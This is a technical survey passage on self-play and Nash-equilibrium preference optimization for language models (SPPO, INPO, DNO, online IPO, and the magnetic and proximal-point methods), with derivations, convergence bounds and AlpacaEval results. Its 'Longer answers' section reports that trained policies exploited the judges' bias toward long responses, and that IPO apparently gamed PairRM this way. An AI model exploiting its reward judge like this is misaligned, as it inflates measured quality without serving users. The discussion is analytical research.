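Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with such a baseline on simulated tasks, none of which involved language. Both methods could query the judge throughout training and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so they differed only in how they computed the reward.

The first SPO experiment on intransitive preferences used three options and three groups of raters, much like the three-rater example. Over a range of group sizes, SPO's choices, averaged over 50 million steps, almost exactly matched the minimax winner. The reward-model baseline usually settled on a single option. Updating the reward model more often, which in theory should have helped, made training unstable.

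A second intransitive task used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. A trajectory lost to any other that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and the judge also rewarded distance from the center up to a radius of 10. Each direction loses to those just ahead of it, so a minimax winner should choose all directions equally often. During training, the robot's end point kept circling the center at a radius of about 10. It covered all directions on average, but the policy kept changing. The theory permits individual policies to cycle like this, and a developer who kept only the last one would not have a minimax winner.

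The second kind of experiment used standard control tasks and a judge that always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. This gave the reward model its most favorable conditions. SPO needed about as many simulated steps as the baseline, and fewer on some tasks. It made about one million queries to the judge, compared with 2.5 million for the baseline, although the researchers had not tried to minimize queries for either method.

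The third kind reversed some of these judgments at random to imitate inconsistent raters. SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks but noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out random errors over many comparisons, while SPO passes the errors in each comparison directly into the reward. Swamy and colleagues had enlarged the queue to 100 trajectories to reduce this noise, and they suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap. A reward model can therefore be the better choice when disagreement is random error around a real score.

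In the fourth kind, the judge preferred a high total reward but required the reward in the last quarter of the trajectory to stay below a limit. A policy that earned exactly the limit in every quarter would collect four times the limit. To exceed that total, a policy had to earn more early and then hold back. SPO consistently exceeded it, while the reward-model baseline often struggled to. The baseline's reward model scored each state and action separately, so it could not represent a rule that applied only near the end. This is a weakness of per-step rewards, and a reward model that scored whole trajectories might have done better.

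## Self-play training losses for language models (2024)

The self-play method SPO trains a single policy against itself, but its experiments involved simulated robots and no language. In 2024, four groups turned its update, or a version with a KL penalty, into losses for fine-tuning language models by ordinary gradient descent. The update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)}}{Z_t(x)},\qquad Z_t(x)=\sum_y\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)},$$

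where $\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)$ is the win rate of response $y$ against the current policy. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\ln Z_t(x).$$

A network can be fitted to this equation one response at a time. The left-hand side depends only on the probabilities of $y$ under two models, and a few comparisons with other responses give an estimate of the win rate. As in REBEL, the obstacle is the normalizing constant $Z_t(x)$. It could be estimated by sampling, but when $\eta$ is large, a few rare responses with high win rates dominate the sum, and a small sample will usually miss them.

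The constant $\ln Z_t(x)$ lies between $\eta/2$ and $\eta$, because a policy's average win rate against itself is ½ and no win rate exceeds 1.

Suppose response A beats response B 80% of the time, and the current policy gives each a probability of ½. Their win rates against the policy are then 0.65 and 0.35. With $\eta=1$, the exact step raises A's probability to 57.4%. The log-probabilities of A and B change by 0.139 and −0.161, and the gap between these changes is 0.3, the same as the gap between the win rates.

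### SPPO: replacing the constant

In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) replaced $\ln Z_t(x)$ with $\eta/2$, the bottom of its range. Their method, SPPO, fits each response separately by least squares:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(\hat{\mathcal P}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right]^2.$$

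Here $\hat{\mathcal P}$ is the average win rate against a few sampled responses. A response should become more likely if it wins more than half the time and less likely if it wins less than half. In the example, the targets are 0.15 and −0.15, close to the exact 0.139 and −0.161. With $\eta=10$, the targets are 1.5 and −1.5, and matching them would require A to have a probability above 1. The best fit then gives A about 90%, while the exact step gives it 95%.

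The value $\eta/2$ is right when there are many responses and every preference between them is an independent coin flip. If the responses have a strict order, the constant is $\ln\frac{e^\eta-1}{\eta}$, which is 0.54 for $\eta=1$ but about 993 for $\eta=1000$, the step size in the experiments. The exact step would then raise the probability of only those responses that win more than 99.3% of their comparisons, whereas SPPO trains the model to raise the probability of the whole upper half.

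The policy also cannot reach targets this large. A response with a 90% win rate would need its probability multiplied by $e^{400}$. How far the policy actually moves must then depend largely on the learning rate and the number of gradient steps.

Wu and colleagues defend the constant by a comparison with policy gradients. At the start of each round, the gradient of the SPPO loss is proportional to

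$$-\Big(\hat{\mathcal P}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x).$$

A gradient descent step on the loss is a policy-gradient step with the win rate as the reward and ½ as a baseline. For random samples from $\pi_t$, a different baseline would change the noise in the gradient but not its average. This argument applies only loosely to the experiments, which used only the best and worst of five responses for training.

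REBEL cancels the normalizing constant by using a second response. SPPO instead gives each response its own target, because a loss on pairs controls only the difference between winner and loser and can fall while both become less likely. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), treats the size of SPPO's preference margins as uncalibrated and adjusts it according to how similar in meaning the winner and loser are.

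If the updates are exact and the step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, the average SPPO policy has a duality gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. This theorem does not explain the experiments, which use $\eta=1000$. At that step size, the same proof guarantees only that the average policy wins at least 0.05% of comparisons against any opponent, regardless of the number of rounds.

### INPO: canceling the constant with pairs

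Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, proposed INPO, which works on pairs and needs no estimate of a win rate. It solves the game with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ toward the reference policy. Its update is the ordinary mirror descent step for that game:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t)}.$$

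Subtracting the logarithm of this formula for $y'$ from that for $y$ removes the constant. Define

$$h_t(y,y')=\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}-(1-\eta\tau)\ln\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}-\eta\tau\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}.$$

The exact step satisfies $h_t(y,y')=\eta\,[\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t)-\mathcal P(y'\succ\pi_t)]$. This still contains two win rates. INPO instead draws two responses from $\pi_t$, asks a judge which is better, and minimizes

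$$\mathbb E\left[\Big(h_t(y_w,y_l)-\frac\eta2\Big)^2\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The target is the same for every pair, yet the minimizer is the exact step.

To see why, hold a pair fixed and average over the judge's verdict. Since $h_t(y',y)=-h_t(y,y')$, the loss becomes, up to a constant,

$$\Big[h_t(y,y')-\eta\big(\mathcal P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\big)\Big]^2.$$

A least-squares fit averages over the opponents drawn from $\pi_t$ for each response, which turns win rates against single opponents into a win rate against the policy. In the example with $\tau=0$, a verdict for A has target 0.5 and a verdict for B has target −0.5. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these average to 0.3, the correct value. In rock, paper, scissors, the targets require every winner to gain $\eta/2$ on the loser, which is impossible for all three pairs at once because they form a cycle.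 If the current policy is uniform, the best fit leaves it unchanged, which is correct because each option wins half the time.

The derivation requires random pairs from the current policy, but Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and ran a knockout tournament to find a best and a worst one. This takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. They trained only on these two responses, and only when the best beat the worst in a direct comparison. This presumably gives a clearer signal, but the proof does not apply to pairs chosen this way.

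The KL penalty gives a guarantee for the last policy. If every log-ratio between a policy and the reference is at most $B$ in absolute value, a schedule of shrinking steps achieves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_T)\le\frac{32\max(B\tau,1)^2}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

The experiments ran for three rounds with $\tau\approx0.0017$, for which the theorem's bound is at least about 2.9 million. The reference policy is already within 300 of the equilibrium by the bound given earlier for Nash-MD, and the theorem's bound would fall below 300 only after about 38,000 rounds.

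### Direct Nash Optimization: a classification loss

At Microsoft, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) also canceled the constant with pairs, but they treated the problem as classification in *Direct Nash Optimization*, or DNO. For two responses, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be their win rates against $\pi_t$. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, DNO fits the prediction

$$\hat z=\sigma\left(\frac1\eta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right]\right)$$

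to the target $z=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ by cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target, which again gives the exact step. In the example, the target is $\sigma(0.3)=0.574$.

The two responses can come from any source, including a stronger model. The error of each step shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but it can be large if the pairs rarely contain the responses that the exact step would favor. Each exact step also produces a policy that beats its predecessor, with a win rate of at least $\tfrac12+\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)$. Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. However, when preferences form a cycle, each new policy can beat the last one while the sequence returns to where it started. The convergence guarantee covers only the average policy.

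The researchers ran a much simpler version. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the theoretical target never exceeds $\sigma(1)=0.73$. The practical loss replaces this target with 1 for the winner and drops the win rates, leaving the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference. To make the replacement less drastic, the researchers kept only pairs with a large difference in quality. They describe the result as a carefully designed iterative DPO.

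The preferences also could not form cycles, because the pairs came from scores. GPT-4-Turbo scored each response on a six-point scale, with all the candidates for that prompt in its context. The experiments therefore test iterated DPO with a strong judge and provide little evidence about general preferences.

### Online IPO and IPO-MD: regression on fresh comparisons

The fourth approach began with a method that has no game in it. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 to maximize the win rate against a fixed source $\mu$, with a KL penalty. Its solution is

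$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathcal P(y\succ\mu)/\tau},$$

and its loss on recorded comparisons is

$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac1{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) replaced the recorded responses with responses sampled from the current policy at every training step. If training converges, the policy is its own opponent, and the formula becomes $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathcal P(y\succ\pi)/\tau}$. This is the equilibrium of the regularized game that Nash-MD solves.

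During training, the gradient of the online IPO loss also points, on average, in the same direction as a self-play policy gradient in that game. Online IPO uses both responses in each gradient, which can reduce noise. The equivalence does not hold for online DPO. For example, with only two possible responses, online DPO settles at the equilibrium only if the judge prefers them equally.

INPO's loss becomes the online IPO loss when $\eta\tau=1$. Each INPO update would then be a full best response to the previous round's policy, so the policy could jump back and forth between rounds. Online IPO avoids this by taking only one small gradient step before sampling again.

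IPO-MD draws both responses from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, as Nash-MD does for its opponent. If the reference has weight $\beta$ in the mixture, then when training converges, the *mixture* is the equilibrium of a game with penalty $\tau/(1-\beta)$. For $\beta=0.125$, the value used in the experiments, this penalty is 14% larger than $\tau$. The result holds only approximately because the researchers again mixed the models one token at a time.

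| Method | Opponent | Loss | Training data in the experiments | Guarantee for the idealized method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | policy at the start of the round | squared error for each response | best and worst of five responses | average policy approaches equilibrium |
| INPO | policy at the start of the round | squared error for each pair | best and worst of eight responses | last policy approaches the regularized equilibrium |
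| DNO | policy at the start of the round | cross-entropy; DPO loss in practice | five responses and one from GPT-4-Turbo | average policy approaches equilibrium |
| Online IPO | current policy | squared error for each pair | two new responses per prompt at every step | regularized equilibrium is where training settles |
| IPO-MD | mixture of current policy and reference | squared error for each pair | two new responses per prompt at every step | mixture is the equilibrium for a larger penalty |

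### Benchmark results

Three of the four groups evaluated their models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, compares each answer with its own answer to the same prompt. Because the judge tends to favor long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length. The models and the judge are now far behind the best systems, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the absolute scores.

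Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct. They split about 60,000 prompts evenly across three rounds and labeled the responses with PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. They also ran iterative DPO and IPO with the same data, and tested a published model that the company Snorkel had trained by iterative DPO.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
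|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 14.7 | 1,676 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 (its best) | 24.2 | 24.5 | 2,028 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 22.3 | 23.4 | 2,189 |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO | 26.4 | 30.2 | 2,736 |
| Iterative IPO, round 1 (its best) | 23.8 | 20.8 | 1,693 |
| Iterative IPO, round 3 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 2,760 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5 | 31.0 | 2,163 |

SPPO kept improving for three rounds, while the group's own DPO and IPO runs declined. Its lead over Snorkel's model is only about two points. SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, the Mistral model rose from 12.6 to 23.3, compared with 20.7 for Snorkel's. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, the score rose only slightly, from 7.51 to 7.59. Accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K stayed near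 its starting value of 42% with SPPO but fell to 32% with iterative DPO.

Zhang and colleagues compared INPO with iterative DPO and SPPO over three rounds. One set of runs started from a supervised model based on Llama-3-8B, and the other from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. In the first set, the judge was either a Bradley–Terry reward model or a preference model that compares responses directly. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

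| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO, reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO, preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO, preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO, reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO, preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.8 | 21.2 | 7.97 |
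| Iterative DPO from the instruct model | 35.4 | 37.1 | 8.35 |
| SPPO from the instruct model | 39.2 | 37.9 | 8.42 |
| INPO from the instruct model | 41.8 | 42.5 | 8.43 |

INPO's lead over iterative DPO on AlpacaEval is 14 points when training starts from the supervised model and six when it starts from the instruct model. Tuning may explain some of this lead, because the researchers tried five step sizes for INPO but ran the baselines from public code and didn't report a similar search for them. Removing the KL penalty toward the reference lowered INPO's AlpacaEval score by only one or two points, although the theorem that the last policy converges depends on that penalty.

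Rosset and colleagues trained Orca-2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model. GPT-4-Turbo supplied sample answers and scores for training, and also judged the answers on the final benchmark.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8 | 7.0 | 1,174 |
| Offline DPO, four passes | 19.5 | 18.2 | 1,884 |
| DNO with only pairs that GPT-4-Turbo won | 21.6 | 19.2 | 1,795 |
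| DNO, three rounds | 22.6 | 25.0 | 2,228 |
| DNO with ten times as many prompts, six rounds | 33.1 | 34.4 | 2,683 |

The paper's abstract reports an overall gain of 26 points, from a raw win rate of 7% to a length-controlled win rate of 33%. The length-controlled rate alone rose by 22 points. In the last round of the three-round run, the trained model's answer beat GPT-4-Turbo's in over 60% of the new pairs. Adding the pairs in which the trained model's answer beat GPT-4-Turbo's or another of its own raised the raw win rate by almost six points but the length-controlled rate by only one.

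Calandriello and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 770 million parameters, to summarize news articles. A preference model with three billion parameters labeled the training pairs, and PaLM 2 judged the final summaries. For each method, the researchers trained three models with the best settings and compared every pair on 2,000 prompts. All the methods in the main comparison used new responses.

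| | Against online DPO | Against Nash-MD-PG | Against reward-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 60.8% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | – | 52.0% | 72.7% |

Online IPO and IPO-MD performed about equally well, with online IPO winning 51.5% of their direct comparisons. Their lead over reward-based training is less certain than it looks, because the researchers chose the reward-based model by comparing it with the supervised model, then chose the settings for every other method by how well it did against that one reward-based model.

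IPO-MD won 61% of comparisons against Nash-MD-PG, although the two methods have the same solution when they use the same penalty and mixture weight. The choice of gradient estimate and settings can therefore matter a great deal even when the underlying game is the same.

### Longer answers

A judge's bias toward long answers affects the training game as well as the benchmark, because a policy can approach equilibrium by writing more. In DNO's training, the average response grew from 162 words to 671 after just the first round, then fell to 361 after the second. Rosset and colleagues regard the jump as computation wasted on a spurious signal, and say they had no good way to control it.

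In the run with more prompts, the first round more than doubled the average answer's length. The raw win rate rose from 7.0% to 10.7%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 10.8% to 9.0%. Later rounds improved the length-controlled win rate.

In the SPPO experiments, PairRM, the judge used in training, preferred IPO's third-round model to SPPO's. SPPO had therefore done worse at the game both methods train on, although GPT-4-Turbo preferred its answers on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long responses, which fits the IPO model's average of 2,760 characters per response. If so, SPPO scored better on AlpacaEval partly because it had optimized the training preferences less thoroughly.

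Length control removes only one of the judge's biases, and it does not test whether people would also prefer the answers. Because DNO uses the same model as teacher, annotator and final judge, the trained model may learn that judge's other biases.

### The game or fresh samples?

Self-play gives the policy an opponent and trains it on responses it has just written, which is called online training. Offline DPO trains on a fixed dataset and has no opponent, so comparing self-play with it cannot separate the effect of the opponent from the effect of online training.

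DNO's experiments suggest that fresh samples matter. DNO had a length-controlled win rate three points above offline DPO, even though offline DPO made four passes over the full set of prompts. In another control, the researchers shuffled all the pairs from DNO's three rounds and trained the starting model on them in one pass. The win rate was 18.6%, four points below DNO's. Since the pairs were the same, they evidently worked better when each batch came from the policy being trained at the time. The shuffled pairs did better on MT-Bench, scoring 7.70 to DNO's 7.48, but MT-Bench has only a tenth as many questions as the win-rate benchmark.

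Calandriello and colleagues also found that online DPO and IPO did much better than their offline versions. They caution that their setting strongly favored online methods, because the starting model already wrote good summaries.

Iterative DPO is a better baseline for testing whether the game formulation helps, since it also uses fresh samples. SPPO, INPO and online IPO all beat it in their own papers. Some of these leads are large, but INPO's results are a reason to doubt that they come from handling general preferences. Preferences cannot form a cycle when the reward model is the judge, yet INPO still beat iterative DPO by nine points on AlpacaEval in that setting. Switching to the preference model added five points for INPO and 0.2 for iterative DPO. Most of INPO's lead must therefore come from its loss or its settings.

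A similar test within SPPO had a similar result. The win rate against the current policy is the payoff in the game, but estimating it more crudely, from two responses instead of five, hardly changed the final length-controlled score (28.3% with two, 28.5% with five).

### When online training helps without a game

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies fresh samples in a setting without a game. It compares the standard online reward-model pipeline with offline DPO, and mostly assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. The online pipeline's advantage is puzzling in this setting because its reward model learns from the same comparisons as offline DPO. The reward model can only lose information about the judges' preferences, and using it to label new responses cannot add any.

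They prove that under ideal conditions the two approaches give the same policy. A policy $\pi$ defines a reward $r_\pi(y)=\ln\pi(y\mid x)$. Suppose that the possible reward models are exactly the rewards defined this way, and that there is no reference policy. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy whose reward best fits the comparisons, then the fitted reward model is $\ln\hat\pi$. The next stage maximizes expected reward plus entropy. Its solution is proportional to $e^{\ln\hat\pi}=\hat\pi$, so it is $\hat\pi$ again. A similar result holds with a reference policy if the policy class contains the solution.

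To find out which condition fails in practice, the researchers trained Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO for both offline and online training, so that a difference in optimizers could not explain the result. The reward models started from the same supervised model as the policies and learned from the same data, with one extra layer to output a score. Online training still produced better summaries than offline training.

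They tested several explanations:

- Online training might keep the policy closer to the reference.
- Sampling from the current policy might make the optimization easier.
- A reward model might be able to learn from a wider range of data than a policy can.

The evidence went against each of these as a full explanation, though it did not rule out a contribution from any of them.

Swamy and colleagues found the most support for a generation–verification gap, which exists when checking an answer is simpler than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. Similarly, a simple rule for judging summaries may be easier to learn from limited data than a policy for writing them, even when the same network could represent both. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for such simple rules, while offline training has to search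 the whole policy class.

This explanation predicts that online training loses its advantage when checking is no easier than generating. The researchers built two such tasks. In one, the summaries were two words long, which makes writing them nearly as easy as judging them. In the other, the preferences came from ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the output. A model that can predict this score must in effect know the reference summary, so it could also write it. The online advantage nearly vanished in both tasks.

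The equivalence theorem does not fully describe the self-play experiments, because their labels came from outside judges such as PairRM or GPT-4-Turbo. Labeling each new response therefore also gave new information about the judge's preferences, a further benefit of fresh samples that iterative DPO can share. The study does establish that online training can outperform offline training without preference cycles or an opponent, so a self-play method's lead over an offline baseline is not evidence that the game helps.

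Even fresh samples from the current policy will miss a good response that the policy almost never writes, so that response will not appear in any comparison. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that because of this, the regret of standard iterative methods for the regularized game grows exponentially with $1/\tau$ in the worst case. A factor of $e^{1/\tau}$, for example, would be about 22,000 for $\tau=0.1$. They add deliberate exploration to the training loss. The regret of one version grows only like $\ln T$, but that version relies on extra optimization routines that would be hard to run on a language model. They also give a simpler version for fine-tuning.

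## Making the final policy converge (2024–2026)

The convergence theorems for SPO, SPPO and DNO cover the average of all the policies that training produces, but developers deploy the last one. When preferences form a cycle, the policy may keep changing during training and never converge.

Suppose a policy for rock, paper, scissors picks rock with probability 0.5 and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each. Counting a tie as half a win, rock wins 50% of the time against this policy, paper 62.5% and scissors 37.5%. A Hedge step of size 1 changes the policy to about (0.498, 0.282, 0.220). This moves the policy toward paper, the best response, but the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy rises from 0.057 to 0.061.

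The same thing happens at every step. An equilibrium $\pi^*$ that gives every option some probability wins exactly half the time against any opponent, so the Hedge formula gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)=\ln\sum_y\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta(\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t)-\frac12)}.$$

The exponents average to zero under $\pi_t$ because a policy wins half the time against itself. The exponential is convex, so the sum is at least 1 and the divergence never falls. A smaller step slows the drift but does not reverse it. The policy favors rock, then paper, then scissors in widening loops, which largely cancel when the policies are averaged.

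### A penalty that pulls the policy inward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, apply a remedy that Samuel Sokota and colleagues had developed in 2022 for games in general. Each step includes a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ toward a reference policy, which acts as a magnet:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\Big[\pi_t(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t)}\Big]^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

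With a uniform reference and $\tau=0.1$, the step from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) now leads to (0.483, 0.288, 0.229), and the divergence falls to 0.050.

The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. Near the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors, each update multiplies the policy's deviation, measured in log-probabilities, by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/12}}{1+\eta\tau}.$$

For $\eta=1$ this factor is 0.946 with $\tau=0.1$, but 1.031 with $\tau=0.01$, so with the weaker penalty the policy still spirals outward.

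The general theorem requires $\eta\le\tau/L^2$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the win rates respond to a change in the policy. The divergence from the regularized equilibrium then shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\tau$ in every step. This is called linear convergence, and it means that each tenfold improvement takes a fixed number of additional steps. Nash-MD's bound falls only like $1/T$, so each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many steps in total.

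### The bias that remains

The penalized game has a different equilibrium from the original one. Its equilibrium policy $\pi^*_\tau$ gets at least ½ in the penalized game against every single response $y$. Rearranging that condition gives

$$\mathcal P(y\succ\pi^*_\tau)\le\tfrac12+\tau\ln\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

With $\tau=0.01$, a response that the reference writes one time in a million can beat the policy at most 63.8% of the time. For a response with probability $10^{-100}$, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The policy may therefore lose badly to good responses that the reference almost never writes.

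Wang and colleagues remove this bias by solving the penalized game, making its solution the new reference, and repeating. The table shows the effect on the three-rater example from the discussion of Nash-MD, with exact solutions for $\tau=0.1$ starting from a uniform reference.

| Games solved | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | KL divergence from the original equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.024 |
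| 1 | 0.403 | 0.313 | 0.284 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.332 | 0.235 | 0.007 |
| Original equilibrium | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.233 | 0 |

The probability of $y_1$ overshoots, but the divergence roughly halves each round. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence always falls and that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game, though the theorem gives no convergence rate for these outer rounds. *COMAL* (2024) uses the same procedure, solving each penalized game with INPO and replacing the reference once that game allows no further progress.

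Moving the reference gives up some of its protection against errors in the preference model. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for keeping a fixed reference. It adds a penalty to the SPPO loss, which has none, and proves last-iterate convergence for a class of penalties broader than the usual KL divergence. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for a 7B Mistral model, from 38.8% to 43.7% for Llama-3-8B, and from 50.5% to 51.8% for a 2B Gemma model.

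The kind of penalty also mattered. Penalizing the usual divergence, from the policy to the reference, raised the raw win rate, while penalizing the reverse divergence shortened the responses. Combining the two worked best on Mistral. The researchers tuned the penalties, which may account for some of the gain.

### Looking one step ahead

A different remedy corrects the direction of the step. The policy in the first example moves outward because it responds to an opponent that is about to change. An extragradient method, also called Mirror Prox, first takes a trial step, then returns to the starting policy and takes the real step using the win rates against the trial policy. From (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the trial step leads to (0.498, 0.282, 0.220) as before. The real step leads to (0.486, 0.288, 0.225), and the divergence falls from 0.057 to 0.053 without a penalty.

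An optimistic method predicts the next win rates from those of the previous round, so it evaluates only one new policy per round instead of two.

Several groups applied these ideas to preference games in 2025. ONPO, by Yuheng Zhang and colleagues, uses optimistic mirror descent without a penalty. EGPO, by Zhou, Fazel and Du, combines a look-ahead step with a KL penalty. *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, by Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), introduces a similar method, Nash Mirror Prox, whose bound does not depend on the number of responses. The paper's comparison of published rates implies the following numbers of evaluations for each tenfold reduction in the divergence from the regularized equilibrium. One evaluation gives the exact win rate of every response against one policy.

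| Method | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 231 | 23,000 |
| EGPO, 3 possible responses | 162 | 1,600 |
| EGPO, 1,000 possible responses | 46,000 | 461,000 |
| Nash Mirror Prox | 25 | 233 |

These methods can also approximate the equilibrium of the original game. A small enough $\tau$ brings the remaining gap below any target $\delta$, by the inequality for the bias. Nash Mirror Prox then needs on the order of $1/\delta$ evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\delta^2$ for plain Hedge self-play. ONPO also achieves order $1/\delta$, but only for the average policy.

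### The proximal-point version

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, the retitled revision of the paper by Tiapkin and colleagues, studies policies represented by a network. It first analyzes plain self-play with policy gradients. Its proof that the last policy converges requires a strong enough KL penalty, because the best response used as the benchmark changes whenever the policy does.

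The proximal-point method avoids this condition by solving a sequence of easier games. Round $k$ adds a second penalty, of strength $\tau/\eta$, for moving away from the current policy $\pi_k$. The two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty of strength $\tau(1+1/\eta)$ for moving away from a geometric mixture of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_k$. With $\tau=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$, each round's game has a penalty of 0.11, eleven times the original. The solution of that game becomes $\pi_{k+1}$, and the target remains the equilibrium of the original game, with $\tau=0.01$. In Magnetic Preference Optimization and *COMAL*, by contrast, the original reference eventually loses its influence.

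If the solver makes a squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each inner game, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_k)\le\Big(1+\frac\eta2\Big)^{-k}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_0)+\frac{2\varepsilon}{\tau^2}.$$

With the same values, the first term shrinks tenfold in about 47 rounds, but the second term multiplies the solver's error by 20,000. For policies that respond to many different prompts, the full guarantee needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples to reach an error of $\epsilon$ in the penalized game, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. It also relies on regularity assumptions that hold for tables of probabilities and certain other policy classes.

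The practical algorithm, Nash Prox, replaces the sequence of games with one continuous run. It adds a second penalty to an IPO-style loss to keep the policy close to a slowly moving average of its own weights. In a small synthetic game with a neural network policy, Nash Prox came closer to equilibrium than Nash-MD, online IPO, online DPO and EGPO. EGPO's look-ahead step did not stabilize training in that game.

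The language-model test started from Gemma-3-4B after supervised fine-tuning. A two-billion-parameter preference model labeled the training pairs, and Gemma-3-27B judged the final responses. Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons against online DPO and 56.3% against online IPO, with 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 points. The extra penalty seems to help, since it is the main difference between Nash Prox and online IPO. Solving the game did not guarantee a better result. Online DPO, which is not designed to find the equilibrium, beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, whereas Calandriello and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on summaries. The researchers left out Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken around a thousand GPU-hours with the available code, so the test does not compare a look-ahead method with the proximal-point method.

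### Linear convergence without a penalty

In December 2025, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that the last policy can converge linearly to an equilibrium of the original game. The method is optimistic multiplicative weights, which Daskalakis and Panageas introduced in 2018. Let $w(\pi)$ be the vector of all responses' win rates against $\pi$, and let $\theta_t$ hold the policy's logits. Each round computes

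$$\theta_{t+1/2}=\theta_t+\eta\,w(\pi_{t-1/2}),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,w(\pi_{t+1/2}).$$

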